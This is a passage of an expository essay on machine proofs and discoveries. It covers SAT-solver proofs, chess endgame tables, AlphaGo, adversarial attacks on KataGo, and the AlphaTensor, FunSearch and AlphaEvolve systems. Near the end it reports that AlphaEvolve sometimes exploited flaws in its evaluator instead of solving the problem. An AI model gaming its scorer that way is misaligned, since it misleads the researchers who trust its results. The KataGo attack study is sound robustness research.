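*The Cardinality of Identifying Code Sets for Soccer Ball Graph* (2024), which discusses proofs of this type, lists the correctness of the encoding as "impossible to formally guarantee". But the Coq work shows that one can at least prove that the formula matches a formal statement of the problem. As with any formal proof, people still have to read that statement, but for Pythagorean triples this is easy.

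### Schur number five and the empty hexagon

In *Schur Number Five*, Heule (2017) used the same method on a century-old problem. He showed that the whole numbers from 1 to 160, but no further, can be coloured with five colours so that no sum *a* + *b* = *c* is all one colour, this time allowing *a* and *b* to be equal. The computation had more than ten million top-level cases and took 14 processor-years. Even compressed, the proof takes up about 2,180 terabytes. Producing and checking this detailed proof took about 36 processor-years, more than solving the problem did. Heule's checker was formally verified in the theorem prover ACL2. He didn't verify the encoding because he considered that unnecessary for a dozen lines of straightforward code.

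The encoding is much less straightforward in the empty hexagon problem. Heule and Scheucher proved in *Happy Ending* (2024) that among any 30 points in the plane, with no three on a line, some six form a convex hexagon with no other point inside it. A set of 29 points with no such hexagon was already known. Since there are infinitely many ways to place 30 points, they ignored the coordinates. They sorted the points from left to right and recorded, for every three points, only whether the third lies above or below the line through the first two. This leaves a finite number of yes-or-no facts, and a formula can define an empty hexagon in terms of them.

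The solver ran for about 17,300 processor-hours on 312,418 cases and produced 180 terabytes of refutations. A formally verified program checked them as the solver wrote them, so nobody needed to store them. Heule and Scheucher called their basic encoding "trusted" because they had no machine-checked proof that it was correct.

Subercaseaux, Nawrocki and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of the Empty Hexagon Number*, proved the encoding correct in Lean. They found that the original argument for it was only a sketch that relied heavily on intuition and left several gaps. For example, Heule and Scheucher had assumed without proof that their above-or-below test for whether a point lies inside a triangle agrees with the usual geometric definition, which is true but not trivial to prove. Subercaseaux and colleagues filled the gaps, generated the formula from Lean and reran the whole computation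 on different hardware, which took 25,876.5 processor-hours. The Lean proof establishes that the theorem follows if the formula has no solution, and a separate verified checker confirms that it has none.

### Whether there must be a reason

Heule, Kullmann and Marek wrote in 2016 that, from a human point of view, proofs like theirs are "a giant heap of random information". A year later Heule and Kullmann defended such proofs against the objection that brute force adds nothing to understanding and gives results that are hard to generalize. They argue that knowledge sometimes matters more than understanding. For example, engineers who use SAT solvers to show that a hardware design can never violate a safety rule mainly need an answer they can trust. They also think that people can learn from a huge proof by studying its structure. Checking one reveals, for instance, which of the original clauses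 it needed. But they concede that this gives limited insight in this area of mathematics, because proofs there typically need a large share of the clauses.

Their defence doesn't answer the complaint about generalizing, because the proof for two colours doesn't settle what happens with three. Heule and Kullmann report that one can colour the numbers up to ten million with three colours without creating a one-colour triple, and they think it possible that nobody will ever know whether this can be done for all positive whole numbers. Heawood, by contrast, derived a theorem even from Kempe's failed proof.

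A brute-force proof doesn't guarantee that a more elegant one exists, although Vice's *200 terabyte proof demonstrates the potential of brute force math* says there usually is one. Heule and Kullmann point out that Gödel's methods can produce short statements that are provable but have only very long proofs. They call such truths "alien" and suspect that the result about 7,825 is a natural example, although nobody has proved that it has no short proof.

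The proof shows both that every red and blue colouring must eventually contain a one-colour triple and that this first becomes unavoidable at 7,825. Mathematicians often find a reason for general statements like the first. A SAT solver settled one case of a conjecture of Paul Erdős about sequences of +1s and −1s by finding the exact length, 1,161, at which a certain imbalance becomes unavoidable. A conventional proof of the general conjecture came later, but it didn't replace the computation of the exact length. Similarly, Schur proved in 1917 that the answer to his problem is finite for any number of colours. His argument gives an upper bound of 326 for five colours, and a later refinement lowers this to 321, but only the two-petabyte proof establishes the true value, 160.

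The second claim does have a partial explanation. Once the colour of 2,520 is fixed, 2,304 numbers have the same colour in every valid colouring of 1 to 7,824. Among them, 5,180 and 5,865 are red, while 625 and 7,800 are blue. Since

5,180² + 5,865² = 625² + 7,800² = 7,825²,

the number 7,825 can be neither red nor blue. Anyone can follow this argument, but it depends on the colours of those four numbers being forced, and only the computation shows that they are. Heule and Kullmann describe the problem as "random-like", with no symmetry apart from the swap of colours. If that is right, 7,825 may simply be where the accumulating constraints happen to become too many, and there may be no more of a reason for it than for the fact that 2^67 − 1 is composite.

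People can still find reasons for parts of a machine's proof. The obvious way to say that six points form an empty hexagon is to require all 20 triangles between them to be empty. Heule and Scheucher noticed that the solver was eliminating some of these conditions as redundant, and they worked out why. Only the triangle formed by every second corner needs to be empty. If one of the three outer triangles contains points, one can replace its outer corner with the point inside it closest to the opposite side. Doing this wherever necessary produces a smaller, empty hexagon. This insight and other improvements cut the estimated computing time from about 1,000 processor-years to about two. The insight explains why the shorter formula is correct, but the proof that 30 points are enough still depends on the computation.

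## Moves in Go and chess that people could not explain

Endgame tables in chess list every legal position with a given set of pieces and record whether perfect play leads to a win, a loss or a draw. Chess players computed them long before SAT solvers produced giant refutations, and the results were certainly correct but came with no explanation. Go programs later produced moves that were just as hard to explain, but nobody could prove that they were right.

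### Chess endgame tables

The mathematician Richard Bellman proposed in 1965 that a computer could solve endgames by working backwards. For an endgame such as king and queen against king, a program first lists every position in which Black is already in checkmate. It then finds the positions from which White can move into one of these and labels them "mate in one". Next it finds the positions in which every legal Black move leads to a "mate in one". Positions from which White can move into one of those are "mate in two". The program repeats these steps until it finds nothing new, and the remaining positions are draws. When a capture leaves fewer pieces, the program looks up the result in a smaller table, so it has to build the smaller tables first.

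A second program can check the result by comparing each position with those one move away. If a position is labelled "mate in two", White must have a move after which every reply allows mate in one. The labels can be consistent throughout the table only if they are all correct, so the table serves as its own proof, though a very long one. King and queen against king has about 40,000 positions, while endings with seven pieces have about 424 trillion. The most compact seven-piece table, completed in 2018, takes up 18.4 terabytes. Work on eight pieces is still under way.

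Grandmasters learned many results from the endgame tables, including that two bishops nearly always beat a knight, although the win can take more than sixty moves. They had thought the knight could often hold out. The rules let a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so chess officials made exceptions for some endgames, then dropped them when the tables revealed even longer wins.

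Learning to play the moves was harder. In 1977 the computer scientist Ken Thompson used his table for queen against rook to defend against the grandmaster Walter Browne. Browne had the queen and, according to the table, could win in 31 moves, but he failed to win within fifty. He studied the endgame, tried again and captured the rook on the fiftieth move. Another grandmaster, John Nunn, searched the tables for patterns that players could use and wrote books about them. But some forced wins take more than five hundred moves, and nobody has turned those into advice. The chess writer Tim Krabbé played through one of the long wins and concluded that a grandmaster understands its moves no better than a beginner.

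### AlphaGo's move 37

In Seoul in March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo won four of five games of Go against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. Its move 37 in the second game became the best-known example of a machine move that people had not expected.

Google DeepMind describes AlphaGo as a system with two neural networks and a search. The policy network proposes the next move. It first learned from thousands of games between strong human players. AlphaGo then improved by playing against versions of itself. The value network estimates who will win from a given position. The search explores possible continuations, one position at a time. It favours moves that the policy network rates as likely and moves that have led to promising positions so far, and it gradually shifts away from moves it has tried many times. AlphaGo then plays the move that the search has explored most.

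Move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it down towards the edge of the board. Lee's stones were on the fourth line from the edge, so AlphaGo's went on the fifth. *The move that taught a machine to dream*, an online account of the game, explains that in classical theory stones there are too high to fight for territory and too low to build influence. AlphaGo's own network, which had learned to imitate strong players, estimated the probability of the move at 1 in 10,000. The account overstates this as the probability "under any human model". The estimate measures how unusual the move was, not how good it was. AlphaGo played the move because its search and evaluations outweighed the low estimate.

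AlphaGo's move 37 surprised both Lee Sedol and the commentators, some of whom took it for a mistake. Fan Hui, the European champion, whom AlphaGo had beaten the previous October, called it beautiful and said it was not a human move. Google DeepMind quotes Lee as saying that he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculates probabilities until "this move" convinced him that AlphaGo was creative. Eight years later, The Decoder reported that Lee was still deeply impressed by the program but feared what AI would do to human creativity. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, also calls the move creative, but he runs the company that built AlphaGo.

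None of these judgements shows that move 37 was the best move, or even that it won the game. According to Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match*, today's programs rate some of AlphaGo's solid, conservative moves against Fan Hui as inefficient. Its odd moves were not always good either. Three days after move 37, in the fourth game, AlphaGo went wrong after Lee's move 78, which many professionals call the "divine move", and lost. Aja Huang of DeepMind later said that the team had fixed the fault and that the corrected program would have kept its advantage.

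### Attacks on KataGo

Go has about 10^172 possible positions, too many for anyone to build a table of the best move in each, and nobody knows another way to prove that a move is good. A player can only check a move with a stronger program, and the evidence for that program's judgment is its win rate.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) shows how misleading this evidence can be. The researchers attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned by playing against itself. The attacker was a second program with a similar design. It trained by playing against fixed copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could see what that network would play in any position but could not see its internal weights. The attacker began with random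 play, so the researchers first matched it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

The first attack worked against KataGo playing without search. The attacker secured one corner and left stones scattered across the rest of the board. KataGo passed, the attacker passed, and the game ended. Under the computer rules that KataGo used in training, an area that still contains enemy stones earns no points, even if those stones are hopeless, so the attacker won on points. It won 99.9% of its games after training with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The attack could be seen as just a trick of the scoring rules. When the researchers forbade KataGo to pass while the outcome was still open, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

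They then trained a new attacker against the patched program, this time with 14% of KataGo's training compute, and it found a more serious weakness. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounds the ring and captures it. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than any human player, the attacker won 97.3% of its games against the unpatched version. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good consumer hardware. In most of its losses, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

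The attacker plays Go badly and loses to amateurs, but people could learn the attack from it. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, studied records of its games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from any program. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other players used the same idea to beat several other leading programs. People now understand the attack well enough to explain it to beginners, but they still cannot explain much of KataGo's ordinary play.

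### Defences

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original attacker soon won only against KataGo's weakest settings. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new version, and it won 47% of its games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was the KataGo developers' own method, after another year of training. A new attacker won 91% of its games against the December 2023 version with a different trick, which made KataGo repeatedly give away two stones for no benefit. The trick worked less well when KataGo searched more deeply. The developers then added examples of it, along with new ring positions, to KataGo's training. But an attacker that used a larger,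 more elongated ring won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

For the second defence, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo then trained against it. KataGo's final version beat all the attackers it had trained against. A new attacker, trained separately with less than 5% of the computing spent on the defender, still won 81% of its games. It won almost no games when KataGo searched eight times as many positions, so the defence did make attacks harder. But the ninth round's attacker, which KataGo hadn't yet trained against, won 42% of its games even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

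The third defence used a different type of neural network. KataGo's developer had suggested that its type, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, had learned a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a strong Go program with a vision transformer, which lacks that bias towards small neighbourhoods. A ring attacker won 78% of its games against it. The researchers now suspect that the cause is the training method, in which a program plays only against opponents like itself.

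To a person, the different ring attacks are minor variations and equally easy to stop, but KataGo had to learn each one separately. People who understand when a group of stones is safe can apply that understanding to shapes they have never seen, an ability KataGo apparently hadn't gained from its training. Even a modest player's understanding is therefore a useful check on a far stronger program.

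The paper appears to be the most recent systematic test of defences. Nobody seems to have published a comparable attack on the KataGo versions of 2025 and 2026, so there is no good evidence that they are safe.

KataGo's win rate was accurate, and the program beats nearly everyone who plays normal Go. But the rate is an average over the opponents KataGo has met. People had used the program for about three years without, as far as the researchers know, anyone exploiting its weaknesses. An attacker that searched for failures found them with a fraction of the effort that had gone into building KataGo. The defended versions' success against the old attacks is weak evidence of their robustness, because they had been trained to beat those attacks. Each new attacker was a more independent test. A SAT solver's refutation avoids this problem because a checker tests every step, so its validity doesn't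 depend on who tries to break it.

### What Go professionals learned

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021 with the moves a superhuman program would have chosen. Scientific American reported that the players' decision quality stayed about level for 66 years and began to improve after AlphaGo's matches in 2016 and 2017. Players also began to depart from known sequences earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, such new moves had on average been worse than familiar ones, but the later improvement was associated with more novelty.

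The researchers say only that AI "may have" improved human decisions. They rate those decisions with a program of the kind that players now train with, so a player who memorises the openings it rates highly will score better without necessarily understanding them. The same applies to a separate study of nearly 750,000 professional moves, described in the University at Albany's *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go*, which found that players' decisions improved when they followed strategies suggested by AI.

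In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) used KataGo to estimate who would end up owning each point of the board, then placed random stones and recorded which groups and disputed areas changed together. A position has higher "tension" when more of the board is linked in this way. In professional games from 1980 to 2026, tension rose to a peak between 2016 and 2019, then settled at a higher level than before AlphaGo. Modern professionals leave more fights unresolved at once, which brings their games closer to those of strong programs.

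AlphaGo alone can't explain the rise in tension, which began around 2008. Cerioli and colleagues point out that this was soon after the first programs with a modern type of search, such as Crazy Stone, but their only evidence for a link is the timing. General improvement doesn't explain the rise either, since stronger amateurs have less tension in their games than weaker ones. They also find that professionals make more errors as fights accumulate, while the programs in their comparison keep their error rates low. So professionals seem to have adopted the programs' style of play without all of the skill that makes it work.

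### Teaching AlphaZero's chess concepts to grandmasters

Game records can't show whether players understand an idea well enough to use it in a new position. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested this directly in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, using the self-taught AlphaZero.

For every position, AlphaZero's network computes thousands of internal numbers. The researchers defined a concept as a set of weights on these numbers, which gives each position a score. To find one, they took a line of play that AlphaZero's search chose and several that it rejected. They then solved for the fewest weights that make the score higher at every step along the chosen line than along the rejected ones. For plans that avoid something, they required a lower score. They used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, so that the concepts would be ones it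 learned late in training.

This produced many candidates, some of them useless beyond a single position. To filter them, the researchers used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student, choosing one that picked the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on others, and for comparison also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. A second filter, for novelty, compared the concepts with the network's internal numbers for human games and for AlphaZero's own. It removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates. The student was a stand-in for a human learner, although the researchers warn that teaching people may be inherently different.

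Four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700, then worked through the surviving concepts. Each first tried to solve a set of puzzles, then saw AlphaZero's move and main line for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. No one explained the concepts in words. The share of puzzles in which they found AlphaZero's move rose for all four:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
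|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Judging by the percentages, the first three players had only 12 puzzles per round and the fourth had 16, so the fourth solved just one more puzzle than before. Together the four went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without AlphaZero's solutions, so part of the gain could have come from practice or from easier puzzles in the last round. Donald Michie, an early AI researcher, had asked for such a comparison in his strictest criterion for machine learning, which required people to do better with the machine's help than by studying the same data alone. However, the scoring may understate what the grandmasters learned, because in their notes on the last round they often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose a different one.

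The grandmasters' comments are better evidence of understanding than their scores. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to its natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to attack a knight, which provokes Black into chasing the bishop away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the same square. The extra move, which looks wasted, draws the pawn forward and weakens the protection around Black's king. In one line, that makes a queen sacrifice work. After seeing AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster could explain why the weakness mattered and how White would exploit it. He had found AlphaZero's plan in none of the four puzzles on this concept beforehand, and he found it in two of four afterwards.

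One grandmaster did not learn another concept, which involves giving up a pawn to gain space. He chose AlphaZero's move in a first-round puzzle but rejected it in a later one because he thought Black could hold on to the extra pawn. AlphaZero's line let Black keep the pawn, since the rook defending it was badly placed, and continued to gain space. Schut and colleagues suggest that people give more weight to material and king safety, and that the grandmaster might have needed more examples.

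## Algorithms discovered by AlphaTensor, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

DeepMind's AlphaTensor uses AlphaZero's method to find ways to multiply matrices (tables of numbers) with fewer multiplications. Unlike in chess, anyone can prove that an answer is correct. In the later systems FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, a language model writes programs that generate the answers, and mathematicians have sometimes learned from reading the programs.

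### Strassen's seven products

Suppose that one 2×2 matrix has the entries *a*₁ and *a*₂ in its top row and *a*₃ and *a*₄ in its bottom row, and that a second matrix has entries *b*₁ to *b*₄ in the same order. The top left entry of their product is *c*₁ = *a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₃, and each of the other three is also a sum of two products. The standard method therefore uses eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

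- *m*₁ = (*a*₁ + *a*₄)(*b*₁ + *b*₄)
- *m*₂ = (*a*₃ + *a*₄)*b*₁
- *m*₃ = *a*₁(*b*₂ − *b*₄)
- *m*₄ = *a*₄(*b*₃ − *b*₁)
- *m*₅ = (*a*₁ + *a*₂)*b*₄
- *m*₆ = (*a*₃ − *a*₁)(*b*₁ + *b*₂)
- *m*₇ = (*a*₂ − *a*₄)(*b*₃ + *b*₄)

Adding and subtracting these products gives the four entries. The first is *c*₁ = *m*₁ + *m*₄ − *m*₅ + *m*₇, which one can check by multiplying out the brackets:

(*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₁*b*₄ + *a*₄*b*₁ + *a*₄*b*₄) + (*a*₄*b*₃ − *a*₄*b*₁) − (*a*₁*b*₄ + *a*₂*b*₄) + (*a*₂*b*₃ + *a*₂*b*₄ − *a*₄*b*₃ − *a*₄*b*₄) = *a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₃

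Everything else cancels. The remaining entries are *c*₂ = *m*₃ + *m*₅, *c*₃ = *m*₂ + *m*₄ and *c*₄ = *m*₁ − *m*₂ + *m*₃ + *m*₆, and expanding each the same way completes the proof. The proof doesn't explain why seven products are enough, or how anyone would think of these seven.

Strassen's method needs more additions than the standard one, but it is faster for large matrices because the entries can themselves be matrices. To multiply two 4×4 matrices, one can divide each into four 2×2 blocks, then use the method on the blocks and again for each product of blocks. This takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. The method works on blocks because the *a*'s always stand to the left of the *b*'s, and order matters in matrix multiplication. A scheme that relies on *ab* = *ba*, such as the one with 21 products for 3×3 matrices in *Fast Commutative Matrix Algorithm* (2019), does not work on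 blocks.

### AlphaTensor

*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) treats every scheme like Strassen's as a decomposition of a tensor, here a three-dimensional table of numbers. For 2×2 matrices, the table has 64 cells, one for each choice of an *a*, a *b* and a *c*. A cell contains 1 if that *a* times that *b* is a term in that *c*, and 0 otherwise.

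Each product in a scheme also has a table. The number in a cell is the coefficient of the *a* times the coefficient of the *b* times the coefficient with which the product enters the *c*. The scheme is correct exactly when its tables add up to the target table. For example, *a*₁*b*₄ doesn't belong in *c*₁, so that cell has to be 0. In Strassen's scheme, *m*₁ contributes 1 to it, *m*₅ contributes −1, and the other products contribute nothing. A computer can easily check the 4,096 cells of a scheme for 4×4 matrices. Finding a scheme with few products is much harder. When Fawzi and colleagues wrote, nobody knew the smallest number of products even for 3×3 matrices.

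AlphaTensor plays a game that starts from the target table. In each move it chooses the coefficients of one product, usually from a small set such as −2 to 2, and subtracts that product's table from what is left. It wins when every cell is zero and loses a point for every move, so it learns to finish in as few moves as possible. Most of the interesting cases have more than 10^12 possible moves at each step, compared with hundreds in chess or Go. As in AlphaZero, a neural network guides the search.

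The network learned from its own games and from five million artificial ones. The researchers made each artificial game by choosing products at random and adding up their tables, which gives a table with a known decomposition. Google DeepMind (2022) reports that the network rediscovered Strassen's method during training.

AlphaTensor's best-known result is a scheme that multiplies 4×4 matrices with 47 products in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. It was the first scheme to beat Strassen's 49. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor reduced the number of products needed to multiply a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 matrix from 80 to 76. By combining its schemes, the researchers improved the record for more than 70 sizes. Others have since beaten some of these records. Within days of the paper's publication, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer multiplied 5×5 matrices modulo 2 with 95 products, one fewer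 than AlphaTensor.

For 4×4 matrices in ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor only matched the 49 multiplications of Strassen's algorithm. But it found more than 14,000 essentially different algorithms that use 49, when people had known only Strassen's. An explanation of why Strassen's algorithm works wouldn't explain the others.

The researchers found a general rule in one set of results. A skew-symmetric matrix is one that changes sign when its rows and columns trade places. AlphaTensor found short schemes for multiplying such a matrix by a list of *n* numbers, for *n* from 3 to 6. The researchers saw a pattern in the four solutions, extended it to every *n* and proved that it works. The rule needs (*n* − 1)(*n* + 2)/2 multiplications, about half as many as the previous method for large *n*. They could find the rule because they had several small cases to compare. The scheme with 47 products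 is a single case, and adding up its 4,096 cells doesn't explain why 47 are enough.

### AlphaDev's sorting routines

In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues treated writing a sorting routine as a similar game. Their system, AlphaDev, adds one processor instruction per move and scores points for correct output and speed. The routines sort only three to five items, but larger sorting programs call them very often.

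The researchers checked routines for sorting three items by running them on every possible order. A routine that only compares and moves items treats any two inputs in the same order alike, so these tests prove it correct as long as they also cover ties. AlphaDev's routine for three items has 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human-written one. The researchers also proved that no shorter routine works, using a brute-force search through roughly 10^32 programs. The search took more than three days, and the method isn't feasible for four or more items.

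The AlphaDev researchers could only measure the speed of their routines. Because timings vary from run to run, they timed each routine on 10,000 random inputs across 100 machines and reported the fifth percentile, assuming that most disturbances slow a program down. They also used AlphaDev on a routine that decodes numbers in Google's data format. The evidence for that routine's correctness was weaker too, because they tested it on 80 chosen inputs.

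People can explain the main trick in AlphaDev's sorting routines. At one point the standard method computes the smallest of three items A, B and C. An earlier step guarantees that B is no larger than C, so AlphaDev's version computes only the smaller of A and B, which saves an instruction.

The researchers translated the routines for three, four and five items into C++ and submitted them to LLVM's standard C++ library, which included them after a review. It was the first change to that part of the library in more than a decade. The new code is up to 70% faster on sequences of five items and about 1.7% faster on sequences of more than 250,000. For five items, they submitted a routine with 43 instructions because it gave more efficient C++ than AlphaDev's shortest, which has 42.

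### FunSearch and the cap set problem

AlphaTensor and AlphaDev built their answers piece by piece. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) instead had a language model write short programs that generate an answer. They called the method FunSearch and tried it on the cap set problem, which Terence Tao once described as perhaps his favourite open question.

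The points are lists of *n* digits, each 0, 1 or 2. Three points lie on a line if, in every position, their digits are all the same or all different. A cap set is a collection of points with no three on a line, and the question is how large it can be. *FunSearch* (Fawzi 2026), a set of slides by one of the researchers, mentions that the case *n* = 4 is the card game SET. There the largest cap set has 20 of the 81 cards. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to *n* = 6. For *n* = 8, the largest cap set they had found had 496 points.

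FunSearch needs an evaluator, which is a program that scores answers, and a skeleton, which the researchers write themselves. For cap sets, the skeleton ranks all the points by a priority function and adds them in that order, skipping any point that would complete a line. The result is always a cap set, so the evaluator only has to count its points. The language model's task is to improve the priority function, which initially gives every point the same priority.

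In each round, FunSearch takes two earlier functions from a database, favouring high scores and short code, and shows them to the model in order of score. The model then writes a new version. If the new function runs and produces a valid answer, FunSearch stores it with its score. The database keeps several separate populations, and from time to time FunSearch wipes out the weaker half and restarts each from a good function in a surviving population. This keeps the search from settling too early on one idea. The researchers used about a million samples from Codey, a Google model trained on code.

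FunSearch matched the best known cap sets for *n* from 3 to 7 and found one with 512 points for *n* = 8. Any two points determine the third point on their line, so a computer can easily check this set by going through about 131,000 pairs and confirming that the third point is never in the set.

### What mathematicians read in the programs

Romera-Paredes and colleagues had both the 512 points and the program that generates them. They noticed that the program tests whether the digit in a given position from the front equals the digit in the corresponding position from the end. They used this to rewrite the set by hand as four groups of 128 points with simple descriptions. One group, for example, consists of the points without any zeros in which at least two of three such pairs of digits match. The construction resembles one that gives the largest cap set for *n* = 6. But the rewritten program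 still contains 32 lists of positions, so the researchers claimed only "a degree of understanding".

The researchers learned more from a second program. Mathematicians want to know how fast the largest cap set grows with *n*. One approach is to find an admissible set, which is a recipe for combining small cap sets into large ones. FunSearch found a recipe that raised the lower bound on the growth rate per dimension from 2.2180 to 2.2184. In its code, the twelve coordinates seemed to fall into four groups of three. The researchers confirmed that rotating the three coordinates within any group leaves the recipe unchanged. They then told FunSearch to look only for recipes with this symmetry. This made the search space much smaller, so FunSearch could handle larger recipes, and the lower bound rose to 2.2194 and then to 2.2202. This was the largest improvement in 20 years, though the lower bound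 is still far below the upper bound of 2.756.

The researchers understood the first recipe well enough to reuse its idea, which would have been much harder with a bare list. People have rarely managed this with a SAT solver's refutation. The last recipe generates 237,984 vectors with a few lines of code. Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that a short program can only generate a large object if the object has a pattern, and that people can then see the pattern in the program. Symmetric objects are rare, but they take less information to specify, so a search that favours short code tends to find them. The researchers loosely compare this to looking for objects with a small description length, which is the length of the shortest program that produces them.

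This explanation is plausible, but it rests on the researchers' own experience of reading the code. They also mention another possible cause, which is that the language model learned from code people wrote, so its programs resemble human code, unlike those of older evolutionary methods. Their results can't separate the effect of short programs from that of training on human code. A restricted AI system would have only the effect of short programs.

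FunSearch also found rules for a practical problem, packing items into as few bins as possible when each item has to be placed as it arrives. The usual rule puts an item in the fullest bin that still has room. Several of FunSearch's rules do this only when the fit is very tight and otherwise leave a larger gap that later items can use. On one set of 100,000 simulated items, one of these rules used 0.03% more bins than the theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79% for the usual rule. People can explain how it works, but the evidence that it is better comes only from tests.

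### AlphaEvolve and the 4×4 matrix

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, extends the method from a single function of 10 to 20 lines to whole files of hundreds of lines. It uses stronger language models and needs thousands of samples instead of millions. According to *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system developed a search algorithm that found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 products, the first improvement on Strassen's 49 in this setting in 56 years. A post in the forum thread *New 4x4 algorithm found* points out that schemes with fewer than 49 products already existed but couldn't be used on matrix blocks.

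AlphaEvolve evolved a program that found a scheme for multiplying two 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. Google DeepMind (2025) describes the program as a numerical optimizer that took 15 changes to evolve, many of them far from obvious. Nobody needs to understand the program to check the scheme, because anyone can add up the tables of numbers that represent the 48 products and compare the total with the table for matrix multiplication.

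*A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, 2025) then improved the scheme by using only rational numbers. The new version works in any arithmetic where one can divide by 2. This excludes arithmetic modulo 2, where AlphaTensor's 47 products were still the record. A catalogue of such schemes at the University of Lille lists 64 transformations that leave the new version unchanged apart from the order of its products. These describe the scheme's structure but don't explain why 48 products are enough. The algebra also assumes exact numbers, but computers round them. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) gives another version with 48 products.

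### A trial on 67 mathematical problems

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner, 2025) reports tests of AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, some of them already solved. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known answer in most cases, improved on it in several, and sometimes fell short.

The researchers used AlphaEvolve in two ways. In search mode, it evolves programs that look for a good mathematical object within a fixed time, each starting from the best object found so far. The result often comes from a chain of specialised programs that people can't easily interpret, although the object itself can still be studied. In generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve has to write one program that solves the problem for every size, and the program's score is its average over many sizes. This is harder, but the programs are easier to learn from. The researchers got more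 general programs when they showed AlphaEvolve solutions only for small sizes.

Georgiev and colleagues report that "in many cases" people or other AI systems could interpret and generalize what AlphaEvolve found, but they don't say how many. Their most detailed example is about Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. The aim is to build one from as few points as possible on a grid with a prime number *p* of points along each side, where lines wrap around at the edges. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve wrote a program that works whenever *p* leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. It gives a set of *p*³/4 + 7*p*²/8 − 1/8 points, or 53 out of 125 for *p* = 5. The two largest terms were already known, so the gain was small. Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, derived the formula and a proof, and AlphaProof, another Google system, formalized the proof in Lean.

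In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof revealed a link to elliptic curves, a much-studied kind of equation, that explained why the remaining error grows as it does. The proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked it by hand. They also found that AlphaEvolve's construction was close to a published one. They hadn't given AlphaEvolve that paper, though the idea may have been in its language models' training data.

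On a related problem, AlphaEvolve produced a promising construction that Deep Think had trouble analysing. The researchers understood it well enough to simplify it by hand and then improve on it with ideas from probability. Tao worked out the improved result in a separate paper.

Georgiev and colleagues also saw AlphaEvolve exploit flaws in the evaluator instead of solving the problem. This could happen, for example, when the evaluator checked only selected points to test whether a function was positive everywhere.

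AlphaEvolve always did much better when used by an expert in the problem than by someone else. In one experiment, it improved at once when the researchers told it what size of answer was possible but not how to reach it. The researchers took only a few hours on average to set up a problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who work with AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and working out what to reward. So some of the difficulty of understanding a problem shifts from reading the answer to writing the evaluator.

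Other groups have built similar systems, including the open-source *CodeEvolve* (2025), which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. According to Fawzi's slides, AlphaEvolve had helped advance hundreds of mathematical problems by June 2026. All these systems need an evaluator that can tell a slightly better answer from a slightly worse one. Romera-Paredes and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that this requirement ruled out proving theorems, since it was unclear how to score a proof that is only partly right.

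## Formalization projects and what their participants learned

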